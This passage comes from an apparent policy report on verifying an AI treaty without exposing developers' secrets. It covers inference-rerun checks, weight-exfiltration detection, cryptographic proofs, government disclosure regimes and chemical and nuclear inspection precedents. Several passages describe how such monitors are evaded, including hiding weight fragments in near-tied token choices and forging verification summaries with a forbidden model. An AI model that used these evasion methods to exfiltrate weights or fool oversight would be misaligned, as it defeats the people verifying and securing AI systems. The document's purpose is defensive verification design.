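Most services also choose tokens partly at random. The software generates the random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so a checker that knows the seed can repeat the same choices.

Karvonen and colleagues give the model the recorded question and answer together and calculate which token it should have picked at each position, given the recorded text before it. This prevents one small difference from changing everything after it, which could happen if the model generated the answer again. It is also typically three to five times faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the positions at once. The checker then measures how far the recorded token's score falls below the best one. A tiny gap is probably due to rounding, while a large one suggests a different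 model, different settings or tampering.

### Error rates and overheads

In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched when the same seed was used. To imitate a dishonest provider, they stored the model's weights in only 4 bits each, which makes a model cheaper to run but slightly changes its answers. The checker could distinguish this version from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens, while subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The only extra work for the server is recording the seed. The tests didn't cover speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

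Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version in which the server saves a compressed summary of the model's intermediate numbers. This version needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit copy. To detect a subtler change, it stored less than half a byte per token when the checker used the same type of chip as the server, and up to 30 bytes in the hardest test. But it can't show that the approved model wrote the text, because a cheat could have a forbidden model write the answer and then run the approved model over it to produce the right summary. This would take extra computing.

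A verifier that treated every mismatched token as cheating would raise constant false alarms, even if fewer than 2% of tokens mismatched. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured honest reruns of four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Only 0.4–1.75% of tokens differed, but 41–87% of answers contained at least one difference. An earlier alarm rule flagged at least 98% of honest sequences of 250 answers.

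Their own test gathers evidence across many answers and gives more weight to wide gaps. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and serving software resemble those used to set up the test, and in a commercial service all three change often. The test also missed some attackers who altered tokens only where two scores were nearly equal.

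Those attackers tried to smuggle out data by choosing particular tokens, which threatens developers as well as verifiers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes logging and rerunning answers to catch a hacked server that hides pieces of the weights in its replies. It estimates that, for one 30-billion-parameter model, the checks would make such a theft more than 200 times slower. One of the researchers works at Anthropic. Developers might therefore install much of this system for their own security, and a treaty could build on it.

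The verifier can avoid statistical judgements if it can reproduce the rounding exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* identifies five things the checker must know:

- the type of chip;
- the weights, in the number format the server uses;
- how the developer divides the model among chips;
- the software versions and any custom code;
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. The developer could instead use software whose results don't depend on the batch size. One version reduced a server's output by about 20%, though DeepSeek reports very little loss with its own version. Exact matching fails if the software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Among the models tested, this affected Kimi-K2-Thinking and some other models with compressed weights.

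### Lightweight proofs

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a check that doesn't require the verifier to rerun the whole model. The developer commits to every intermediate number in a calculation and reveals one random path through it. The verifier checks the arithmetic along that path, from the output back to the input, in about 12 milliseconds. On the same computer, the older system zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof for the same 7-billion-parameter model.

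The method could distinguish Llama 2 from a version its developer had trained further for conversation, the sort of substitution a treaty verifier would worry about. The researchers also tried to forge the intermediate numbers, but no forgery passed on any of about 3.5 million paths.

But a more careful cheat might alter very little. If a layer contains 4,096 numbers and the cheat changes one, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that number. No one yet knows whether the method can protect language models against every kind of tampering. The method also assumes that the architecture is public. The proofs expose some of the weights, so a developer could send the proofs to a simple checking device in a guarded room instead of to the verifier. That device would need far less computing power than a cluster that reruns the model.

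### The secrets in a serving system

| What the check touches | Why a rival would want it | Exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | To run the model | Machine |
| System prompts | To copy how the developer steers its product | Machine |
| Safeguard classifiers | To learn how they work, or find requests that get past them | Machine |
| Serving optimisations | To answer requests at lower cost | Machine for exact reruns; approximate ones may avoid custom code |
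| Traffic volume | To estimate revenue and growth | Machine, if the fingerprints don't reveal it |

Serving optimisations are the methods a developer uses to get more answers from each chip. They include choosing a number format, dividing the model among chips, grouping requests, and writing custom code for the slowest calculations. Most are ideas a rival could reuse with its own models.

An exact rerun requires nearly all of these details, while the approximate method can tolerate some differences in hardware and software. A developer with unusually efficient serving code might therefore prefer the approximate method, even though it makes cheating slightly harder to detect. With either method, only the machine needs access to the code.

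Developers can easily overlook traffic volume as a secret because it isn't in any file they would think to protect. If a company serves a trillion tokens a day at an average price of $5 per million, its daily revenue is $5 million, or about $1.8 billion a year. A rival who saw the daily figures could tell whether a new product was succeeding or whether a large customer had left. The figures also show what optimisations are worth. If computing costs were half of that revenue, cutting them by 20% would save $500,000 a day.

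The fingerprints could reveal these figures even though they hide the contents. A trillion tokens a day is about 4 terabytes of text, so a tap that sent one fingerprint per megabyte would send about 4 million a day, and anyone could estimate the traffic by counting them. The tap should send fingerprints at fixed time intervals, and the verifier should check a fixed number of exchanges each day, not a fixed percentage. Records of batch sizes must stay inside the checking equipment because they show how busy the service is.

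The recorded traffic also contains customers' private data, which is another reason to let only machines read it.

### Public products and internal use

Inspectors can learn a good deal about a public product by buying access under ordinary names. Karvonen and colleagues point out that their method can't check a closed model from outside, because it needs the weights. But the verifier could send the answers it bought to the vetted cluster, which would check them against the approved model. The developer would have to supply the random seeds used to generate them. Testing only with randomness switched off would avoid this, but a dishonest developer could then use the approved model for those requests and another model for everything else.

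Test purchases could also show whether the developer's records are complete. If an inspector bought an answer on Tuesday and it doesn't appear in Tuesday's records, some traffic must have bypassed the taps.

None of this works for a model the developer uses only internally. The *System overview* draft includes an example rule that would require approval even for internal-only deployment. To enforce that rule, the verifier would need taps inside the data centre, because an AI agent could receive its task, do the work and save the result without sending anything through the building's outside connection.

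Developers increasingly use their own models for AI research, and the tasks they give those models may reveal more than the serving system does. An employee might ask a model to find out why a new reinforcement learning method becomes unstable, and attach the training code, the hyperparameters and the results of ten failed experiments. A sample of such requests would expose research ideas the company hasn't yet used in any product. A rival could also infer from a sudden rise in internal use that the company has a powerful new model.

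The machine has to process these requests to check which model answered them, but it doesn't have to identify their subject. A rule against particular uses would be more intrusive, because the machine would have to interpret each task and might report something about it. If a rerun failed, a person investigating the fault might also need to read the request. Developers could reasonably ask for a stricter procedure for internal research, such as having the machine do several more reruns before anyone reads the request.

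A rule on internal use would also need an exemption for testing, because a developer has to run a new model to find out whether it is safe enough to approve. The agreement could allow each unapproved model a limited number of test operations, which the checking equipment would have to count separately for each model. A developer could try to get around the limit by changing a model slightly and declaring each version a new model. Counting related versions together would prevent this, but the equipment would need the training records that show how they are related.

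## What do AI developers already disclose to governments?

The checks described so far would be new, but AI developers already give governments a good deal of information about their models, some because laws require it and some under voluntary agreements. These laws and agreements differ in which secrets the developer describes, how precisely, who reads the description and what that reader may do with it. The European Union requires the most disclosure.

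### The European Union's technical documentation

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer AI models in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, except for some open models, to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. They hand it over only when a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, requests it.

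The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires the documentation to include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices, the origin and cleaning of the data, and the training compute and training time. These requirements touch all six secrets except the weights. Developers of the most powerful models must also describe how they tested the models and what they found.

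The annex doesn't fix the level of detail. A voluntary code of practice does so for companies that sign it, through the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. The recommended lengths are 20 words for the architecture, 400 for the training process and 300 for how the developer cleaned the data. An answer such as "a transformer architecture" is acceptable for the architecture. The form's sample description of training names a common optimisation method and the number of passes over the data, but not the learning rate or the batch size. A competitor would learn little from answers like these.

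The numbers on the form are more revealing. The AI Office gets fairly exact figures, while national authorities get ranges or rounder numbers for most items, a distinction that a treaty could copy. The table shows what each would receive for the earlier example model, which has 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 50 trillion tokens using 50,000 chips for 100 days.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities |
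|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.0 × 10^12 | 500 billion to 1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 5.0 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Training compute (operations) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Training time | 100 days; 5 million chip-days | 3 to 6 months |
| Computing needed to generate 100,000 tokens (operations) | 2.0 × 10^17 | 2.0 × 10^17 |

The AI Office can work out more than the developer reports on the form. Dividing tokens by parameters gives a ratio of 50 tokens per parameter. An outsider who estimated the model's size after release would know this ratio only to within a factor of nine. Dividing chip-days by days gives the number of chips. If the AI Office also knows the chips' peak speed, it can calculate that they ran at about 35% utilisation, which is a fair sign of how good the training code is.

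The ranges for national authorities protect less than they appear to, because the last row lets an official work out both figures that the form gives only as ranges. At two operations per parameter for each token, the official can divide 2.0 × 10^17 by 200,000 to get 1 trillion parameters, then multiply that by six and by the number of training tokens to get a training total of 3 × 10^26 operations. For a mixture-of-experts model, the first calculation would give the number of active parameters. Anyone drafting a treaty declaration with ranges would have to check every combination of answers, not each answer separately.

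The form also has a place for evidence of which model the developer is describing. The suggested evidence is a secure hash if the developer distributes the model's files, or a web address if it sells access. Only the hash is a commitment of the sort described earlier, because the company can change the weights behind a web address. The form therefore provides no such commitment for closed models, even though a verifier would want that most.

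*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories to the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency rules. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list. The law still applies to them, but it doesn't require them to use the form.

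### Notice of a large training run

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". *Article 52* requires its developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model passes that threshold or the day the developer knows that it will. The notification period can start before the model passes the threshold because, according to a recital, developers plan training and allocate compute well in advance.

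The notice discloses part of the compute schedule. The example run performs 3 × 10^24 operations a day and would pass 10^25 on its fourth day, so the developer would have to notify the Commission by about day 18, with more than 80 days of training left. If the developer had committed the chips to the run a month before starting, the notice would be due about two weeks before training began.

The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer can apparently leave out the planned total and the end date, which a rival would use to predict a release. The Commission must also publish a list of these models, but with due regard for trade secrets, so it should be able to leave out unannounced models.

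### The public summary of training data

Everything above goes to officials, but the Act also requires every developer, including those with open models, to publish a summary of what it trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the format and states what developers may keep secret. Developers name the large public datasets they used, describe their other sources in prose, and choose one of three very broad ranges for the total amount of text, images and so on. They don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources, or precisely how they select and clean the data.

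Developers must list the top 10% of the websites they scraped, ranked by amount of content. For a company that scraped 5 million sites, that would be 500,000 names. A rival could use the list to decide where to collect data, but not how much weight to give each source or when in training to use it. A developer that trained its model on another model's answers must also name that other model if that model is on the market, so a developer that distills a competitor's product without permission must either admit it publicly or break the rules.

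The Commission required less detail for licensed and private data than for public datasets. The public therefore learns less about data a developer paid for or made itself than about data anyone could have collected. This is probably the right approach for protecting the data mixture.

### Confidentiality and the power to demand more

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act protects the information officials receive. Officials may request only strictly necessary data, must keep it secure and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees enough confidentiality.

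Critics think this favours companies. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that the Act doesn't define "strictly necessary", while a company can often block access just by calling something a trade secret. Rules the Commission adopted in July 2026 partly address this complaint. In cases that might end in a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify its claim for each document, and can treat the document as not confidential if the company doesn't.

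The same rules also let the Commission go well beyond the documentation form. The EU AI Act's *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model and request access, including to source code, if documents aren't enough or if it is investigating a serious risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that this access can cover the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model, and anything else the developer's employees can access. It doesn't settle whether source code includes training code.

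On paper, then, a European official can open files that a treaty inspector would only need a machine to process. The Commission can also tell a developer to turn off logging of what evaluators do, and the developer is not allowed to impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluators. Both provisions could conflict with the limits on outgoing data that protect weights from theft. Without a log, a developer could not find out afterwards what an evaluator had copied.

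The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to an expert but not veto one. The rules are more detailed when a company facing a fine wants to read the evidence, some of which may have come from a competitor. The Commission shows the unedited documents only to named outside lawyers and experts, who may not use them for anything else. If one of them takes a job with that company or another in the same market within three years, the Commission must be told. An inspectorate could adopt that rule, and might well want to forbid such jobs for a time.

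The European Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it says its first choice is to talk with developers about compliance. Developers that give incomplete or misleading information face fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

### What the US government receives

The United States briefly had a compulsory reporting system. Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government which powerful models they were training or planned to train, who held the model weights, how those weights were protected, and how the models performed in safety tests. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of very large computing clusters.

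The White House used thresholds of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster with fast internal connections. The 50,000 chips in the example would be exactly at the cluster threshold. At full speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

Under the order, developers disclosed their compute schedules to the government, but not their weights, architecture or data. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports automatic and quarterly (Winston & Strawn, 2024). Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

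The remaining disclosures are formally voluntary. CAISI, the government's testing body, has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST described the newer agreements as covering testing and did not mention weights, training data or code.

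On 2 June 2026, Trump created another channel for disclosure with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It covers models with advanced abilities in cyberattack and cyberdefence, and the head of the National Security Agency decides which ones qualify, using classified tests. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other selected partners. The order promises to protect confidential information and intellectual property, and rules out compulsory licensing. According to The Next Web, an earlier draft included a mandatory 90-day review and stronger reporting duties.

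The order doesn't specify what "access" includes. The law firm WilmerHale warned clients in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that they would have to negotiate how the government handled trade secrets and weights. The Congressional Research Service expected that participating companies might face more probing questions about architecture and training data. It also pointed out that a government collection of sensitive details about many companies' models would attract hackers, a risk that applies equally to a treaty verifier.

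Officials finished the detailed framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but didn't publish it. People who were briefed have revealed some of its contents. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), Nolan wrote that it reportedly covers only closed models and that officials asked companies for versions close to release instead of early checkpoints. The models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Even the developer's own staff would have limited access during the review, which is a real drawback for a company that relies on its newest model for research.

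Asking for nearly finished models also reveals less, because one finished model doesn't show how quickly it was improving. It reveals only what the model can do and that its release is probably about a month away.

In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to also disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). If detailed enough, these disclosures could reveal the research ideas that developers guard most closely.

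### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The largest of them must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

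None of this requires a developer to disclose any of the six secrets. Publishing such a plan reveals that a company has passed 10^26 operations or intends to, but that is no longer surprising. The law also lets developers make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

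The redaction rule works well for published reports because readers can see that something is missing, and officials may later be able to compare the redacted and full versions. It would work poorly for a treaty, because an inspector cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contains a training technique or evidence of a violation unless a person or machine that both sides trust can read it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Like SB 53, it mostly covers how developers manage risk, not how they build models.

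California's AB 2013 comes closer to revealing a valuable secret, the makeup of a model's training data. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of that data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of data, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, how it cleaned them and when it collected them. The developer can give the number of data points as a range and doesn't have to disclose the proportion of each dataset in the mix.

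xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, days before it took effect. It argued that its choice of datasets, their sizes and its cleaning methods were trade secrets, and that forcing it to publish them amounted to taking its property without compensation. It also argued that the law compelled it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, largely because xAI had described its secrets in general terms and hadn't shown that the law would make it reveal them.

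The more precisely a company describes a secret in court, the more it gives away. Courts can avoid this by sealing documents, and a treaty would need a similar procedure for disputes over whether an inspector's request went too far.

All these state laws also face opposition from Washington. In December 2025 Trump signed an order intended to counter state regulation of AI.

### China's filing rules

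China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, which in practice includes any popular chatbot, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The measures do not cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

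The filing covers the type of algorithm, its purpose and the provider's assessment of its risks. Officials can then require the provider to explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its rules for labelling data and how the algorithm works, and to give them "necessary" technical and data support. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The rules don't mention weights or training code by name, but the requirement for "necessary" support is broad and might cover them.

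Chinese rules are mostly about content. A 2024 technical standard has providers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand and confirm that at least 96% are acceptable. Similar sampling checks have been proposed for treaties, but here the provider, or a firm it hires, does the checking and the government reads the report. A sample of 4,000 shows little about the data mixture, but it can estimate the share of unacceptable material to within about one percentage point.

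### Secrets and regimes compared

The table covers rules in force in December 2026, plus New York's, which start in January. "On request" means the developer must answer if officials ask.

| Secret | European Union | US government | California and New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The Commission can demand access during an evaluation | Voluntary access to models; terms unpublished | Nothing | No specific duty |
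| Data mixture | Sources public; general description on request; no exact proportions | Nothing required | Sources and types public in California; sizes in ranges | Sources, size and types on request |
| Architecture | Short description and parameter count on request | Nothing required | Nothing | Algorithm type filed; explanation on request |
| Hyperparameters | Key design choices on request | Nothing required | Nothing | Possibly part of the explanation |
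| Training code | General description of methods on request; source code during an evaluation | Nothing required | Nothing beyond how developers clean data | No specific duty |
| Compute schedule | Notice at 10^25 operations; duration and total on request | Nothing since 2025, though a preview hints at a release date | That a developer has reached or plans to reach 10^26 | Nothing |

### Does this show what developers can tolerate?

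Developers comply with these rules and have kept building and selling models, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they could disclose the same information under a treaty. The European evidence is the most useful, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies and the Commission is a foreign regulator. If telling foreign officials a model's parameter count and training compute were ruinous, at least some of these companies would probably have refused to sign the code or left the European market.

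But compliance shows only that a company loses less by disclosing than by refusing. A developer making a profit of $2 billion a year in the EU would comply with rules that cost it $1.5 billion in lost secrets, and outsiders would see the same behaviour if the rules did it no harm. A treaty would also be compulsory, so developers would probably comply with it. The difficulty would come earlier, when they lobbied their governments not to sign.

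The most intrusive rules have also had little time to cause problems. Under the code they have signed, companies record short descriptions and a few numbers, and keep most of this in their own files until the AI Office requests it. The power to demand weights and source code is only months old. The largest fine is usually 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with sales of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, less than the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. A developer might rather pay the fine than hand over its training code, although the Commission can also order a model off the market.

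American cooperation is also hard to interpret because companies that fear losing a product launch may hand over more than they are comfortable with. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models and so removed them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the programme is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a frequent critic of the administration, but these events support its argument.

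xAI's behaviour suggests that the audience matters at least as much as the information. The company went to court to avoid publishing a general summary of its datasets, and stayed out of the EU code's chapter on transparency. Yet it agreed to let CAISI test its models before release, which from a commercial point of view seems much more sensitive. The difference is that CAISI belongs to xAI's own government and keeps what it learns to itself.

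A treaty inspector would be a different kind of recipient, and might answer to one of the few states whose own developers could use a stolen recipe. The American government is already wary of much friendlier recipients. In September it briefly tried to keep new models from Britain's testers. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear by mid-October whether the unpublished framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

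An agreement would need to give a verifier its own right to the information regulators already hold. The EU's confidentiality rules provide for sharing with regulators in other countries, under suitable arrangements, but don't mention an international inspectorate.

Existing regimes also rely heavily on developers to report honestly. A regulator can accept a company's compute figure because it can inspect the company or fine it if the figure is false. Under a treaty, the government that would impose the fine may have told the company to lie. The disclosures developers tolerate today are mostly declarations, and checking what is declared is the harder part of a treaty.

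Current practice suggests that developers would accept disclosing a few items to treaty inspectors. They already accept publishing the broad sources of their data, and telling a foreign but friendly regulator a model's size, its total training compute and that a large run is coming. A treaty that asked for these in ranges, and delayed releasing the dates, would add little to what they already disclose, even if a less friendly government received the information. No government routinely receives exact data proportions, hyperparameters or training code, so current practice offers no evidence that developers would accept inspectors seeing them. When the Commission first uses its new powers to demand a leading developer's weights or source code, the developer's response will be much better evidence of what developers would accept than anything so far.

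## How did chemical and nuclear inspections protect business secrets?

International inspectors have checked declarations inside commercial factories for decades. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants, and the IAEA inspects plants that make nuclear fuel. In both industries, equipment that makes a legal product could also make a weapon or the material for one, and companies want to hide their methods from competitors. Broadly, the companies disclose the quantities and flows of their materials but keep their process know-how secret. Governments tried to set up similar inspections for biological weapons, but the negotiations collapsed in 2001, partly because of concerns about industrial secrets.

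### What inspectors look for at a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with hardly any commercial use, including nerve agents such as sarin. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that manufacturers also use in inks and dyes. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War that the plastics industry now uses in large amounts.

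Under the convention's Verification Annex, inspectors at a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals have to establish that:

- the plant has no Schedule 1 chemicals, and above all isn't making any;
- the amounts of Schedule 2 chemicals it made, processed or used match its declaration;
- nobody has diverted those chemicals to weapons.

Inspectors don't need the company's recipe to compare the raw materials that came in with the products that went out, look at the equipment or test samples. The company can usually hide the temperature, pressure and catalyst that make its process cheaper than a competitor's. Customer records are harder to hide, because shipping papers may be the best evidence that a chemical went to a legitimate buyer.

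The declarations are less precise for less dangerous chemicals. Companies declare actual annual totals for Schedule 2 plants, but for Schedule 3 plants they only have to choose a range for each chemical made: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or more than 100,000. A company that made 1,100 tonnes of phosgene declares the same range as one that made 9,000, so a competitor can't work out either company's market share.

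Ranges work well here because the convention doesn't limit how much phosgene a company may make for peaceful purposes, so compliance doesn't depend on the exact total. Compliance with a limit on training compute might depend on the exact amount used.

The ranges also matter because many governments see the declarations. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the convention, requires the organisation to routinely pass each country's annual declarations to the other members. There are more than 190 members, and many have chemical companies. A company should assume that a foreign competitor's government will see anything it declares. What inspectors learn on site can stay with far fewer people.

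### Rules for handling what inspectors learn

The annex lets inspectors request only the information they need. They may not record anything they learn by accident that is unrelated to compliance, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Photographs and plans needed only to inspect one plant can stay locked up there. The OPCW also has to store information, where it can, in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant.

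In its policy on confidentiality, the OPCW (2017) sets three levels of protection.

| Level | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a country's or company's interests | Routine correspondence; general reports on inspections |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished information about production processes; general cost information; inspection reports |
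| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples; process flow diagrams; process settings; lists of customers and the amounts they bought |

A country chooses the level of protection for the information it provides, but it can't use secrecy to conceal a violation. If an inspector accidentally sees sensitive information unrelated to compliance, that information gets the highest level by default. This is sensible, since the OPCW has no use for it.

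The policy counts dust, filters and soil as information because someone could analyse them, and warns that inspectors' clothes and belongings could also carry information out. A full laboratory analysis of a sample might reveal a company's secret catalyst along with any nerve agent.

The convention therefore lets a country under inspection restrict the analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. OPCW inspectors can run their portable analyser in a "blinded" mode, in which the software compares everything in the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches, so the inspector does not see what else the sample contains. This is the chemical inspection method closest to the guarded cluster proposed for AI.

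Other protections depend on OPCW staff keeping their promises. They sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, and the annex forbids them to reveal confidential information even after they leave. A country gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see confidential information about it. The Director-General must investigate suspected breaches and can waive an employee's legal immunity in serious cases. But the OPCW itself isn't liable for a breach by its staff, so a company whose valuable process was leaked couldn't recover its losses from the organisation.

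Congress partly filled that gap for American companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, they can sue the US government for harm that OPCW inspectors cause. The act protects two classes of business information:

- Records that inspectors may not examine unless the convention requires it. These include financial, pricing, personnel, research and patent data, and sales and marketing data other than shipments.
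- Information that inspectors may well need to see but that officials must keep confidential afterwards. It includes chemical structures, plant designs, operating methods, and the types and quantities of chemicals a plant uses.

Chemical inspectors lose little by ignoring research data, because a company's research laboratory handles tiny amounts of material compared with its factory. Ignoring research data would work less well at an AI developer, where a forbidden training run could pass for research.

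### Managed access during a challenge inspection

A member country that suspects another of cheating can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection at almost any site, including one the other country never declared. The inspected country may then limit what inspectors see, which is called managed access. The Verification Annex suggests removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and displays, logging off computers, and letting inspectors enter only some buildings, which they choose at random. A country that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way.

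These methods are less tested than their age suggests, because no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. They would also need changes for AI. When a control panel is covered, inspectors can still examine tanks, pipes and samples, but if an AI developer logged off its computers, they could do little except count the chips.

### Measuring uranium around a secret step

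Nuclear inspections depend more heavily on measurement. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agree to let the IAEA account for their nuclear material. These agreements are modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, which limits the agency to the minimum information it needs. If a country considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors can study the design documents on the country's premises without taking copies, as long as they can easily consult the documents again. The country can also object to individual inspectors.

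INFCIRC/153 also lets a country ask the IAEA to draw a boundary around a production step that involves commercial secrets. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves, without needing to know what happens inside. Suppose the following amounts cross the boundary around part of an enrichment plant, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction:

- in: 10,000 kg of natural uranium containing 0.711% uranium-235, or 71.1 kg;
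- out: 1,000 kg of product containing 4.5%, or 45 kg;
- out: 9,000 kg of leftover uranium containing 0.29%, or 26.1 kg.

The two outputs together contain 71.1 kg of uranium-235, so nothing is missing. If inspectors could find only 65 kg, they would want to know where the other 6.1 kg had gone. Real measurements never match perfectly, so the agency has to decide how large a gap to investigate.

This method protects the secret step completely, but its serious weakness is that it can miss undeclared production. If the operator secretly brought in another 1,000 kg of uranium and removed everything made from it, the declared amounts would still balance. Inspectors also couldn't tell whether the machines inside had briefly made weapons material. At centrifuge plants, this weakness led to more than ten years of argument over whether to let inspectors inside.

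### Opening the centrifuge halls

A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant connects thousands of them in groups called cascades. Power stations typically use uranium with 3–5% uranium-235. Uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and weapons generally use about 90%. The same machines can produce all of these levels if the operator joins the cascades end to end or runs the product through again.

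The most valuable secrets in an enrichment plant are in the centrifuges, especially the rotors and bearings that let them spin so fast without breaking. A competitor could use those designs to make cheaper fuel, and a government could use them to start a weapons programme. Operators therefore kept inspectors out of the centrifuge halls. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview from the American national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalled that staff at the Almelo plant in the Netherlands refused inspectors entry. He said the agency couldn't give assurance, by checking only from outside, that nobody had diverted uranium or enriched it further.

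In November 1980 the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. The talks were difficult even though the six countries were allies. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) uses government records to show how much disagreement there was among Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which ran an enrichment business together. By late 1981 the British and the Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over the enrichment plant at Almelo.

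The American delegation contributed a study of the possible compromises. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, considered 290 combinations of instrument, purpose, location and working arrangement for a plant that the United States was planning in Portsmouth, Ohio. They judged 84 of them practicable and reduced these to ten strategies, including:

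- inspectors carry radiation detectors around the hall every week to every month;
- inspectors take the same measurements from an overhead crane;
- the agency installs detectors inside the hall and visits only a few times a year;
- plant staff carry sealed detectors around while the inspectors wait outside;
- detectors on the roof or behind openings in the wall take readings from outside the hall.

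Gordon and colleagues found that access to the hall floor would give inspectors most of the information they needed, but would also expose the most technology. They expected any part of the floor to reveal about as much as any other, so dividing it into permitted and forbidden zones wouldn't help much.

Gordon and colleagues also considered having an employee carry a video camera to confirm that the instruments were in place. They rejected this because the plant would control the camera and could film the wrong equipment. For the same reason, detectors carried by plant staff would need a tamper-resistant device to prove where each reading came from. Similarly, if an AI developer ran a test on its own machines, inspectors could not be sure which model it had tested. A fingerprint of the weights would help them identify it. The study was preliminary, and Gordon and colleagues warned that nobody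 had yet established whether the ten strategies would work.

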